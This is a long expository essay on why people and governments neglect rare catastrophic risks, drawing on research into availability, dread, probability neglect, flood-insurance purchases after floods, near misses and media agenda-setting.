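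Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, but those who imagined the obscure ones rated their chances lower than students who had only read about it did. Presumably they took their difficulty in imagining the symptoms as a sign that the disease was improbable. Schwarz explained the assertiveness results in a similar way, and the failures to replicate those results are a reason for some caution here. The disease was also fictional and the participants were students. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence that asking people to imagine a danger can make it seem less likely.

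Many catastrophic risks are described in terms that, like "inflamed liver", are harder to picture than a headache. "Systemic failure of the banking sector" gives a reader nothing to picture. The petrol prices that worried so many Americans in the summer of 2008 were much easier to picture. If Sherman and colleagues are right, a campaign that urges people to think hard about an abstract danger could do worse than no campaign, unless it also supplies the details that people cannot imagine on their own.

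Adding details to a story makes it less probable, because each detail also has to come true. Suppose a pandemic could begin in ten equally likely ways, and a writer describes one of them so vividly that readers think of little else. Readers may raise their estimate for pandemics in general, which might be an improvement, but they may also watch for the wrong beginning. Government planners can make the same mistake. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 counted a failure of imagination among the government's failings, but more imagination helps only if planners consider more than one scenario.

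### Dread and unfamiliarity

Availability concerns how people judge frequency, but when people call something risky, they usually mean more than the number of deaths. In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic (1987) summarised a decade of research in which he and others asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as whether the harm is delayed and whether those exposed have any control over it. Ratings on many of the characteristics were correlated, and a statistical technique called factor analysis reduced them mostly to two broader factors.

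The first factor is dread. A hazard scores high on it if people feel that they cannot control it, that it could kill many at once, that its consequences are fatal and that its risks and benefits fall on different people. Nuclear weapons are an extreme example. The second factor is unfamiliarity, which Slovic calls "unknown risk". It is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects, as genetic engineering was at the time of the research.

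Dread predicted what the public wanted much better than the other factor did. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people considered it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths much more closely. When people ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk, students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth.

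These findings imply that severe but unlikely catastrophes would alarm people greatly, since most would score high on dread and many on unfamiliarity too. Yet such risks are nearly absent from answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question. Slovic's participants rated hazards from a list, so their answers measure how much a hazard concerns people, not how readily it comes to mind. Dread probably determines how strongly people react once something has reminded them of a danger, and has much less effect on whether they think of it in the first place.

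Availability and feeling are thus rival accounts of how people judge risk. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) tested them against each other in *How Do People Judge Risks: Availability Heuristic, Affect Heuristic, or Both?* ("Affect" is psychologists' term for an immediate good or bad feeling about something.) The researchers asked students in Switzerland to estimate how many people various causes of death kill, to rate how risky each cause is, and to put a value on saving a life from it. They then checked whether these judgements followed the cases the students could recall or the dread each cause aroused.

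Overall, recall of cases in the students' own social circles predicted the judgements best, and cases from the media added very little. Feeling also played a part, and it mattered relatively more for the ratings of risk and the value of saving a life than for the estimates of deaths.

The comparison does not apply directly to catastrophes that have never happened, because all the causes in the study were killing people. A student who can recall two cases of lung cancer and none of botulism has some basis for ranking them, but the same student can recall no cases of nuclear war or asteroid impact and so cannot rank those by recall. Feelings may then influence the judgment more, because people have little else to judge by.

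### Probability neglect

People can give a rare catastrophe too much weight as well as too little. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is.

His evidence includes an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

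| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A person who cares only about the average outcome should pay *p* × *L* to avoid a probability *p* of losing *L*. For a $20 loss, that is $0.20 at a 1% chance and $19.80 at a 99% chance. People's answers about money were close to these amounts. For the shock, they were willing to pay less than 50% more to avoid a 99% chance than a 1% chance. Once people had pictured the shock, its probability had little effect on how much they would pay to avoid it.

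Sunstein ran a similar experiment with law students, using the risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, and others read that the death would be gruesome and painful. In both groups, a tenfold difference in probability changed the amount students would pay to avoid the risk by far less than tenfold.

The same weakness could produce both probability neglect and the neglect of rare catastrophes, although they look like opposites. In both cases, people respond little to the probability. A yearly risk of one in a hundred may feel the same as no risk to someone who has no image of the event, and much the same as one in ten to someone who has a frightening image. If so, concern should change abruptly when people acquire an image, as a whole country does at once after a shock, and then stay out of proportion to the odds for as long as the image lasts.

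It is hard to decide how vivid a warning should be. A campaigner who wants attention for a neglected danger has good reason to describe victims and ruined cities. But if Sunstein is right, the same description will work about as well for a danger a thousand times less likely, so a public that responds to it has not necessarily become better at telling serious risks from trivial ones. Sunstein's remedy is for governments to rely on experts who compare probabilities and costs, although he accepts that widespread fear is itself a harm that governments may sometimes need to reduce.

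He told participants the probability and measured what they would pay at that moment, so his experiments also do not show whether their concern would last. People who have pictured a nuclear war do not usually prepare for one in the weeks that follow.

### How people judge human extinction

Nobody could ever remember human extinction, so people can only imagine it. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked more than 2,500 people in Britain and the United States what they thought of extinction. Most considered it bad and thought humanity should try to prevent it, so the public is not indifferent when a researcher raises the subject.

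The study also used a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all of them agreed on how to rank the outcomes. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

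Parfit thought the second difference, between 80% of humanity dying and everyone dying, was much greater because the survivors of the smaller disaster could recover and have descendants for perhaps millions of years, while extinction rules out all of those descendants. Only about a quarter of participants in the basic version of the study agreed. The rest seem to have compared the number of deaths among people alive today, which rises more between no deaths and 80% than between 80% and 100%.

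Participants' answers depended on the scenario. A little under half considered extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras instead of humans, and about the same share did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. Both changes make individual deaths less prominent, which makes it easier to think about the loss of the species. More participants also agreed with Parfit when the researchers explicitly asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and a large majority did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future.

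People who disagree with Parfit have not necessarily made an error. Many philosophers doubt that we have strong reasons to bring future people into existence, and someone who shares that doubt could give the majority answer after careful thought. But that answer should not then depend so much on whether the victims are humans or zebras. It seems more likely that many participants judged the deaths and gave little thought to the absence of future people, which is much harder to picture.

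The study measures how bad people think extinction would be, not how probable they think it is. It suggests that describing a catastrophe as a threat to humanity's whole future adds less urgency than advocates might expect, because most listeners may not see much difference between a disaster that kills everyone and one that kills most people.

### Disaster films and virtual floods

If people neglect a danger because they cannot picture it, a film could in principle help them picture it without living through the disaster. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that many readers must have noticed that an accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw a film about one. They had no data on this and expected the change to be temporary.

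Ten years later, an American television film provided something like a test. On 20 November 1983, the network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the towns around it. About 100 million people watched. Before the broadcast, supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would turn the public against the arms race, and conservatives feared that it would.

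Schofield and Pavelchak (1985) reviewed the effects of the film *The Day After* in *American Psychologist*. Watching it made people think about nuclear war and how grim survival would be, but their views on defence policy changed little. One reason may be that most Americans already thought nuclear war would be horrific, as Fiske's review found, so the film could hardly make it seem worse. The film could make people think more about nuclear war for a while, but that would not help them judge whether a freeze would make war less likely.

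The publicity also makes the film's effect hard to measure. News programmes, schools and churches discussed the film for weeks beforehand, so many people who did not watch it had still heard a good deal about it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers may therefore miss part of the effect.

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film released in May 2004, global warming disrupts Atlantic circulation and brings on a new ice age within days. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz surveyed the American public around the film's release. His post-release sample had 529 adults, 139 of whom had seen the film. Among those viewers, 49% said it had made them more worried about global warming, 42% said it had made no difference, and 1% said it had made them less worried.

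Viewers were also more likely than others to be somewhat or very concerned about global warming (83% compared with 72%). With samples of that size, the eleven-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points either way. People who were already concerned may also have been keener to see the film. Leiserowitz still found a difference after adjusting for political views and other characteristics, but such adjustments cannot account for every difference between people who saw the film and people who didn't.

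Even if the film caused the whole gap, it could hardly have changed national opinion, because only about one American adult in ten saw it in the cinema. Raising concern by eleven points among a tenth of adults raises the national figure by about one point, which an ordinary poll would not detect, and Leiserowitz found no general change in public opinion. Most films about disasters have smaller audiences, whereas a shock reaches nearly everyone, including people who would never have chosen to watch a film about it.

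Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?*, found that British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* were more concerned about climate change after seeing the film, but thought climate change less likely to cause extreme events. Many also had trouble telling the science from the fiction. The film's frozen New York was vivid, but viewers could see that it was far-fetched, and some of their disbelief may have spread to more realistic forecasts. An image can therefore raise worry while lowering judged probability, and a poll about worry alone would miss the second effect.

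Virtual reality may come closer to experience than cinema does, since it puts people inside the event and can show it happening to something like their own home. In *After the Virtual Flood*, Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2022) had people in the Netherlands go through a simulated flood. Afterwards, these people invested more in flood protection in an experimental game than people who had not been through the simulation. This is better evidence than a statement of concern because participants had to give up money, though only a small sum and not the price of protecting a house. The Dutch also already know what a flood is, and showing them one in their own street is much easier than showing people a catastrophe that nobody can yet picture convincingly.

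## How years without a disaster lower concern

Like the official in the first section, most people can expect to go thirty years without seeing a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. Roughly three towns in four will avoid a local danger, such as a flood on one river, for that long, and their residents could easily conclude that it doesn't happen. If the danger is national or global, everyone has the same quiet thirty years, so people can't learn from a disaster in a neighbouring town.

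Some fall in concern is justified after years without a disaster. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of thirty years without a disaster is 74% if the risk is 1% and 97% if it is 0.1%. After thirty such years, by Bayes' rule, the person should lower their probability that the risk is 1% from 50% to 43%. Their average estimate of the yearly risk then falls from 0.55% to 0.49%. This justifies only slightly less concern, but people's concern often falls much more than that.

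### Learning from descriptions and from experience

People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a leaflet that gives the odds of a side effect, or from their own experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether the two lead to the same choices. They used six pairs of gambles and 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see a random outcome. They then chose one button for a draw that counted towards their pay.

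The pair most like an insurance decision offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points, like a premium, and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average (0.1 × 32), so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons.

Across the six problems, the median was only 15 presses in total, or about seven per button. If a button has a 10% chance of a loss, someone who presses it seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). In this problem, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its true probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, 6 took the gamble. These 13 were thus nearly as cautious as the students who had read about the loss, though the numbers are very small.

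Later work has found the same difference. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, compared with an average of 36 points in the original study. But the gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, as they do when deciding whether to pay for protection. In those choices, the gap was also larger for rarer outcomes.

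### Small samples and recent events

Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the trials that Wulff and colleagues examined, people stopped sampling before seeing every possible outcome. Those who keep sampling are still more likely to see too few rare events than too many. Hertwig and colleagues calculated that if 1,000 people each draw twenty times from a gamble that includes an event with a 10% chance of occurring, 392 will see the event fewer than the expected two times and 323 will see it more than twice.

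People may also give too much weight to recent events. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The later half predicted 75% of the final choices, and the earlier half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among a person's last few experiences, so favoring recent ones would give it less weight, even for someone with long experience.

The best way to maintain concern depends on whether people lack information about a risk or have stopped thinking about it. A town's records could inform a young family that has never seen a flood. Another leaflet may not help a couple much if they were flooded twenty years ago and no longer think about it, because they already have the information.

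The evidence that people give more weight to recent events is weaker, however. Wulff and colleagues found that later draws mattered more when people could decide when to stop, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People who can decide when to stop may do so as soon as a few draws seem to settle the question. Their last draws would then predict their choice even if they remembered the earlier ones perfectly.

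Researchers also disagree about whether the description-experience gap persists once people have seen a fair sample. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a dispute that began when other researchers suggested that small samples explained the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues looked at trials in which the frequencies people saw were close to the true probabilities, and still found a gap in five of six problems. But Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the pattern reversed once they controlled for biases in sampling. The answer makes little practical difference for catastrophic risks, because most people have never seen the event and almost nobody has a fair sample.

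The button experiments are also much simpler than decisions outside the laboratory. Olschewski et al. (2023) point out that participants mostly make repeated choices between two options based on numbers. Outside the laboratory, people usually have both description and experience to draw on, which Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call powerful but imperfect teachers. For example, an American who has never lived through a nuclear war has still read about one. The experiments can't show which source has more influence when a person has read a warning and then lived through twenty years without a disaster.

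### Risks that people treat as zero

One account is that people ignore a risk altogether once they think its probability is below some threshold. Years without a disaster might matter less if people instead took only slightly less precaution when their estimate of the probability fell slightly.

The idea grew out of research on insurance. A team led by the economist Howard Kunreuther interviewed 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas, half of them insured, and 1,000 in earthquake areas, and found that people were reluctant to insure against natural hazards. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues then ran laboratory studies, reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.

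Standard economic theory predicts the opposite. A 10% chance each year of losing $1,000 and a 0.1% chance each year of losing $100,000 both cost $100 a year on average. Most people could absorb the smaller loss but might lose their home to the larger one, so insurance against the larger one should be worth more to them.

Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations. One is that the pain of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, so that losing $100,000 feels less than a hundred times as bad as losing $1,000. The other is the threshold. If *p* is the yearly probability, *L* the loss and *p\** the threshold, a simple version is:

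willingness to pay ≈ *p* × *L* if *p* ≥ *p\**, and 0 if *p* < *p\**

A homeowner who ignores any risk with a yearly chance below 1% would buy flood insurance if she estimated the chance of a flood at 1.2%. If a few quiet years lowered her estimate to 0.9%, she would buy none, although her expected loss had fallen by only a quarter. Such a threshold could therefore turn a small, justified fall in concern into complete neglect.

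The threshold can't be the same for every danger. In the electric shock experiment described earlier, people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock, so a frightening image can evidently keep people from treating a small probability as zero. The preference for insuring small losses may not be universal either. Theil, an insurance researcher in Vienna, tested the effect of stating probabilities in different ways and reported results that contrasted with those of Slovic and colleagues.

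If there is a threshold, describing the same risk over a longer period should change what people do. A 1% yearly risk is a 26% risk over thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰), which few people would regard as negligible. The explanation based on the pain of large losses doesn't predict this change, since the loss is the same size either way. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, which Kunreuther co-wrote, considers this approach for protective decisions such as buying flood insurance, where people either accept a guaranteed cost or risk a much larger one. In experiments, people tend to be more willing to pay for protection when they see the figure for the longer period.

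Stating a risk over a longer period can also mislead. Thirty years of risk should be compared with thirty years of premiums, and a homeowner who sees only the risk may buy too much insurance. Almost any danger can look urgent over a long enough period. A yearly risk of one in 10,000 becomes nearly 10% over a thousand years, but no household or government plans that far ahead.

### Flood insurance before and after a flood

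American flood insurance shows what people do when they have a good description of a risk and little experience of it. Most communities have decades of flood records and detailed maps of which properties are at risk. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014) examines how many people bought insurance before and after large floods.

Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so homeowners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and doesn't raise it after a flood, so a change in purchases is unlikely to be a response to the price. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance*, a study of Georgia from 1978 to 2010, found that the price had relatively little effect on how many households bought a policy.

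Gallagher obtained government data on every flood insurance policy in the country. His main data cover 1990 to 2007, when 92% of the counties he studied had at least one flood that the president declared a disaster. He compared the number of policies per person in each community with the number in the year before a flood, adjusting for fixed differences between communities and yearly changes in each state.

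Flood insurance purchases showed no trend in the years before a flood. They were 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish them from their pre-flood level. These are percentages of the existing number of policies, so in a town where 100 households had insurance, about nine more bought it. Most uninsured households did not buy insurance even after a flood.

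Insurance coverage declined much more slowly than public attention did after the shocks of 2001 and 2020, when the share of Americans naming terrorism or COVID-19 fell by more than half within about a year. One reason may be that insured homeowners get a renewal notice every year and only have to pay it, so they can stay insured long after they have stopped thinking about the danger.

Purchases rose by about the same amount after expensive floods as after cheap ones. They also rose and fell in the same way when a community was flooded again, so people had not learned from the first flood that the risk was permanent.

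### Floods on television

Insurance purchases also rose in communities that had escaped the flood but were in the same television market. They rose by about 3%, a third as much as in the flooded communities, and stayed higher for six years. A television market is a group of counties that receive the same local stations, and it can stretch for more than 400 miles, as the one around Minneapolis does.

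Gallagher separated the effect of television from the effect of living nearby. Once he accounted for television markets, being close to a flood made little difference to flood insurance purchases, except in communities just outside the flooded counties. Local stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Purchases also rose more when the flood affected a larger share of the market.

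As described in the previous section, media reports had little effect on people's estimates of how many people various causes kill. The flood results suggest that news can still change what people do, perhaps by reminding them of a danger they already knew about. But people responded no more strongly when the flood struck the county whose flood history was most like that of their own county, although such a flood should be better evidence of their own risk.

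### Learning and forgetting

A sensible person might also buy insurance after a flood, because a flood is evidence that floods are likely. Gallagher therefore asked whether homeowners were responding as they would if they gave equal weight to every year on record. In that case, their estimate of the yearly probability after *t* years with *S* floods would be:

E[*p*] = (*S* + α) / (*t* + α + β)

α and β represent the homeowner's initial beliefs. The larger their sum, the more evidence it takes to change those beliefs. Gallagher's alternative gives less weight to older years. Each year counts for a fraction δ as much as the year after it, so a flood nine years ago counts δ⁹ as much as a flood today. The formula stays the same, but *S* and *t* become weighted totals.

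To see the difference, suppose two towns have identical flood records for fifty years. In year 51, only one has a flood, and neither has one in the next nine years. Suppose also that α + β = 10, so the residents' initial belief counts for as much as ten years of observation. The table shows how much higher residents' estimate of their yearly risk would be in the flooded town than in the other. The value of 0.8 for δ is only an illustration.

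| | Just after the flood | Nine years later |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally (δ = 1) | 1.6 points higher | 1.4 points higher |
| Older years count less (δ = 0.8) | 6.7 points higher | 0.9 points higher |

People who give every past year equal weight have little reason to react to one more flood, and no reason to stop reacting nine years later. People who discount the past react strongly and then return almost to where they began, which is much closer to how insurance purchases changed. In Gallagher's simulations, the equal-weight model predicted too small a jump in purchases and too slow a decline, and the best fit always had a δ below 1, meaning that older years counted for less.

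The decline in policies could be due to people moving rather than forgetting. Gallagher's data show the number of policies in a community, but not which households dropped theirs. On average, about 5.5% of a county's residents in a given year had just arrived. At that rate, roughly two in five would be new after nine years, and many of them may never have heard about the flood. A model in which residents never forget, but know only about floods since their arrival, could also reproduce the rise and fall in policies.

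The evidence that newcomers explain the decline in purchases is mixed. Purchases fell quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones, which fits that explanation. But counties with many new arrivals did not differ reliably from those with few. The decline also fits the availability heuristic, since a recent flood is easier to recall. Whether residents forgot or were replaced may not matter for predicting a town's level of precaution, but it matters a good deal for the remedy, because newcomers need to be told about the flood while long-standing residents need to be reminded.

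### Near misses

A year without a disaster may still include a close call, such as a hurricane that turns away hours before it would have struck a city. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but didn't, because of good fortune. They argue that near misses can lead people to do less to protect themselves from hurricanes, although it would seem natural to take more care after one.

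According to Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public often took less protective action if they had experienced a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane. The experts' results are more worrying, since an expert should know that escaping harm once doesn't make the next storm weaker.

A near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people underestimated later dangers and took greater risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened can have the opposite effect. A family whose house is untouched by a storm may conclude that the house is safe. If the same storm drops a tree through the roof of an empty bedroom, the family can see that someone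 sleeping there could have been hurt.

It is usually a mistake to treat near misses as evidence that a city is well protected. Suppose five hurricanes have approached a city in twenty years, each with a one-in-ten chance of striking it. The chance that all five miss is 59% (0.9⁵), so the city's escape is very weak evidence of how well protected it is. The approaches are still a warning, because they show that hurricanes come near the city about once every four years. People who count only disasters will miss that warning and see twenty safe years.

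The experiments mostly asked people about hypothetical storms, and real evacuations have not always followed the same pattern. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after many people had evacuated, and Hurricane Fran then threatened the state. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, and the unnecessary evacuation for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. However, the two storms came in the same season, and one false alarm may not be enough to change people's behaviour.

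### When ignoring a small risk is reasonable

Some neglect of rare events may be a sensible use of limited attention, because a person who tried to study every one-in-a-million risk would have time for nothing else. Economists call this rational inattention. Gallagher accepts that it could explain his results, since people may be rational to ignore old floods if learning about them takes a lot of effort.

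The button experiments give this argument some support. In the problem with the 32-point loss, each point was worth two cents, so a student who took the gamble gave up an average of 0.4 cents, which would hardly have justified twenty more presses. People also look harder when more is at stake. In one experiment that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, participants with ten times the usual incentives drew 33 samples instead of 11. But a gap of 13 percentage points remained between their choices and those of people who had read the odds.

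But a reasonable rule for ignoring risks would depend on the size of the loss as well as its probability. Attention is worth its cost *c* when:

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *r* is the share of the expected loss that a person could avoid by paying attention. For a homeowner with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing a $100,000 house, *p* × *L* is ten cents, and ignoring the danger is clearly right. At a yearly chance of 1%, it is $1,000, which easily justifies spending an hour studying a flood map. In the threshold account, people look only at *p*, so they will ignore the largest possible losses as readily as trivial ones that are equally unlikely.

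Information about flood risk is also easy to get. Communities display their flood maps publicly, and buyers of homes in the high-risk zone receive documents about it. Gallagher notes that homeowners still seem less able to use information from many years ago, although the maps summarise it. Rational inattention also does not easily explain why people respond equally to relevant and irrelevant floods on television. Someone who has already decided to think about floods should want to know whether the flood in the news has anything to do with their own river.

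Most flood insurance policies cost 30 to 40% more than the expected damage, so going without one may be reasonable for some people. Gallagher did not have the data to work out who would be better off with insurance. A few people who bought it after a distant flood may have bought too much.

The argument for inattention is strongest for dangers that individuals can do almost nothing about. If a pandemic that would kill a million people in a country has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. A citizen who studies the subject will barely change that figure, so *r* is close to zero. A government programme that reduced the expected toll by a tenth would save an average of 1,000 lives a year, which would justify the full-time attention of many officials. Most citizens can therefore reasonably leave pandemics to the government, provided that somebody there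 is working on them, but years without a pandemic give citizens very little evidence about whether anyone is doing that work.

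## How risks reach the media and government agendas

Citizens who can't monitor a danger themselves depend on journalists to bring it up and on officials to act on it. In the simplest account, news outlets cover a danger, the public comes to see it as important, and politicians respond to the public. Researchers have tested the first step, from news coverage to public attention, for more than fifty years, and it holds up fairly well. The step from public attention to government action is much less reliable, and journalists may have nothing to report about a catastrophe that has never happened.

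### From the news to the public

*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) reports a study of 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 American presidential campaign. The researchers asked the voters to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying, and counted political stories in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served them. Across the main issues, prominence in the news had a correlation of 0.967 with how important the voters judged each issue to be.

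That number is limited evidence of media influence because it rests on a handful of broad issues and doesn't establish whether voters were following the media. Editors may print what readers already care about, or both may be reacting to the war in Vietnam. McCombs and Shaw accepted that their correlations did not prove that the media set the agenda. They did find some evidence against the idea that voters notice only news about their favourite candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about their own side.

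In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), the communication researcher G. Ray Funkhouser compared news coverage and public opinion with real conditions to separate the influence of the press from that of events. Over the decade, coverage in news magazines correlated at 0.78 with answers to the most-important-problem question, but it followed the problems themselves much less closely. Coverage of Vietnam, campus unrest and urban riots peaked before the events did. In a companion paper, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s*, he concluded that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve the attention at the time they received it.

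In Texas, the share of people who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, even though crime was falling. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, report that newspaper coverage of crime correlated with public concern at 0.70 over two and a half years, and at 0.78 for stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person. Rising crime can't explain the change, so this is better evidence of media influence than the Chapel Hill study. Politicians who campaigned on crime could still have driven both the coverage and the concern.

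Media coverage can rise while a danger shrinks, or stay near zero while it grows. Weaver and colleagues judge the evidence on agenda setting to be mixed but positive on the whole, especially for issues that don't directly affect most people's lives. A catastrophe that hasn't happened is an extreme example. People could see petrol prices for themselves in 2008, but almost everyone has to learn about the risk of an engineered pandemic from someone else.

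### What experiments add

To isolate the causal effect of news coverage, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) edited real newscasts for *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to converted offices at Yale University each day to watch what they believed was the previous evening's news. The researchers inserted four stories about weaknesses in American defences, totalling eighteen minutes, into the newscasts shown to 13 of the residents. Another 15 saw no stories about defence.

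The group that saw the inserted stories ranked defence sixth of eight problems at the start of the week and second a day after the last broadcast. Its rank in the other group hardly changed. A second experiment produced similar effects for defence and pollution but none for inflation, which participants had already given an average score of 18.5 out of 20.

The groups were very small, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted longer than a day. Participants rated problems named in the questionnaire, so the experiment measured concern rather than salience. It is still the clearest evidence that a few minutes of coverage can make people consider a problem more important when the problem itself has not changed.

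King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, ran a field experiment with 48 American news outlets, most of them small. Persuading the outlets to take part took nearly five years. In each run of the experiment, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then chose at random which week the articles would run. They used the other week to estimate how much Americans would have discussed the policy area without the articles.

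Across 35 such experiments, the articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area by 19.4% on the first day. The effect faded to about zero by the sixth day. Over the week, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an ordinary day's volume but only 10.4% of the week's. The 62.7% figure is the one usually quoted. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

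The articles' publication dates were chosen at random, so the extra discussion must have come from the articles rather than events. People posted without being prompted, which makes their posts a closer measure of salience than answers to a poll question. Despite the paper's title, King and colleagues did not measure what Congress or any agency did. Their articles had to be publishable in either week, which ruled out breaking news and makes the experiment more relevant to a danger that no event has put in the news. A handful of small outlets can get people talking about a subject on an ordinary day, though apparently for less than a week.

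Getting people to talk about an issue does not necessarily change what they want done about it. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, run with the German news site Focus Online and more than 15,000 participants, that compared the effects of true and false stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality. The stories had a large effect on readers' factual beliefs but almost none on their political attitudes or the policies they favoured, at least in the short term. An article about weak pandemic defences might likewise inform readers without making them demand stronger ones.

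### Kingdon's three streams

Even when the public does want something done, officials need a proposal and a reason to act on it now. The political scientist John Kingdon built his account of this around what he called streams, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise the three streams as follows:

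- The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention. Officials learn about them from indicators (statistics that track a condition), from feedback on existing programmes, and from crises.
- The policy stream holds the proposals that specialists have worked out, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- The politics stream holds the party balance in government, the demands of interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood.

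Kingdon described problems, policy proposals and politics as three streams that run largely independently. Big changes become possible when a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political situation come together, a moment he called a policy window. Advocates he called policy entrepreneurs wait for a window and then present their existing proposal as the answer to whatever opened it.

For rare catastrophes, timing is the main difficulty. Suppose officials are willing to act for one year after a disaster, but a good law takes three years to draft. Unless somebody started drafting it at least two years before the disaster, officials will pass whatever else is available, which may have been written for a different problem. Specialists who work on a danger that nobody is asking about may therefore be doing useful work, even if they have no influence for decades.

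An election or the scheduled renewal of a law can open a policy window, just as a disaster can. Kingdon's account is much better at explaining why a window opened than at predicting when the next one will. After a law passes, one can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that preceded it. A proper test would also have to count the times when all three were present and no law passed.

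### Long stability and sudden jumps

Baumgartner and Jones tried to explain why most government policies barely change from year to year while a few change enormously. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, borrowing the term from a theory of evolution in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

Their explanation is limited attention. A legislature can seriously debate only a few subjects at once, so it leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, such as an agency, a committee and the industry they oversee. The specialists mostly agree with one another and make small adjustments, while information that doesn't fit their view builds up without much effect. When a subject reaches the full legislature, new people bring new ideas about what the problem is, their interest attracts others, and changes neglected for years can happen within months.

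Limited attention alone can make budgets jump, even when needs grow smoothly. Suppose a government has 100 programmes, and the amount each one needs grows by 1% a year. If officials could review everything, every budget would rise by 1% annually. If they have time to review only five programmes a year, 95 budgets stay the same while five rise by about 22%, to make up for twenty years without a review (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22).

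Statisticians can measure how far a set of changes fits this pattern with kurtosis:

K = E[(*x* − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here *x* is the yearly change, μ is the average change and σ is the standard deviation. Raising the differences to the fourth power gives extreme changes a lot of weight. K is 3 for the normal, bell-shaped distribution and about 18 for the made-up government.

If officials responded to many independent pieces of information in proportion to their importance, budget changes should roughly follow a normal distribution. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues pooled decades of yearly changes across categories of American federal spending and found more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and far more huge ones than a normal distribution would have. Researchers have since found the same pattern in other countries' budgets.

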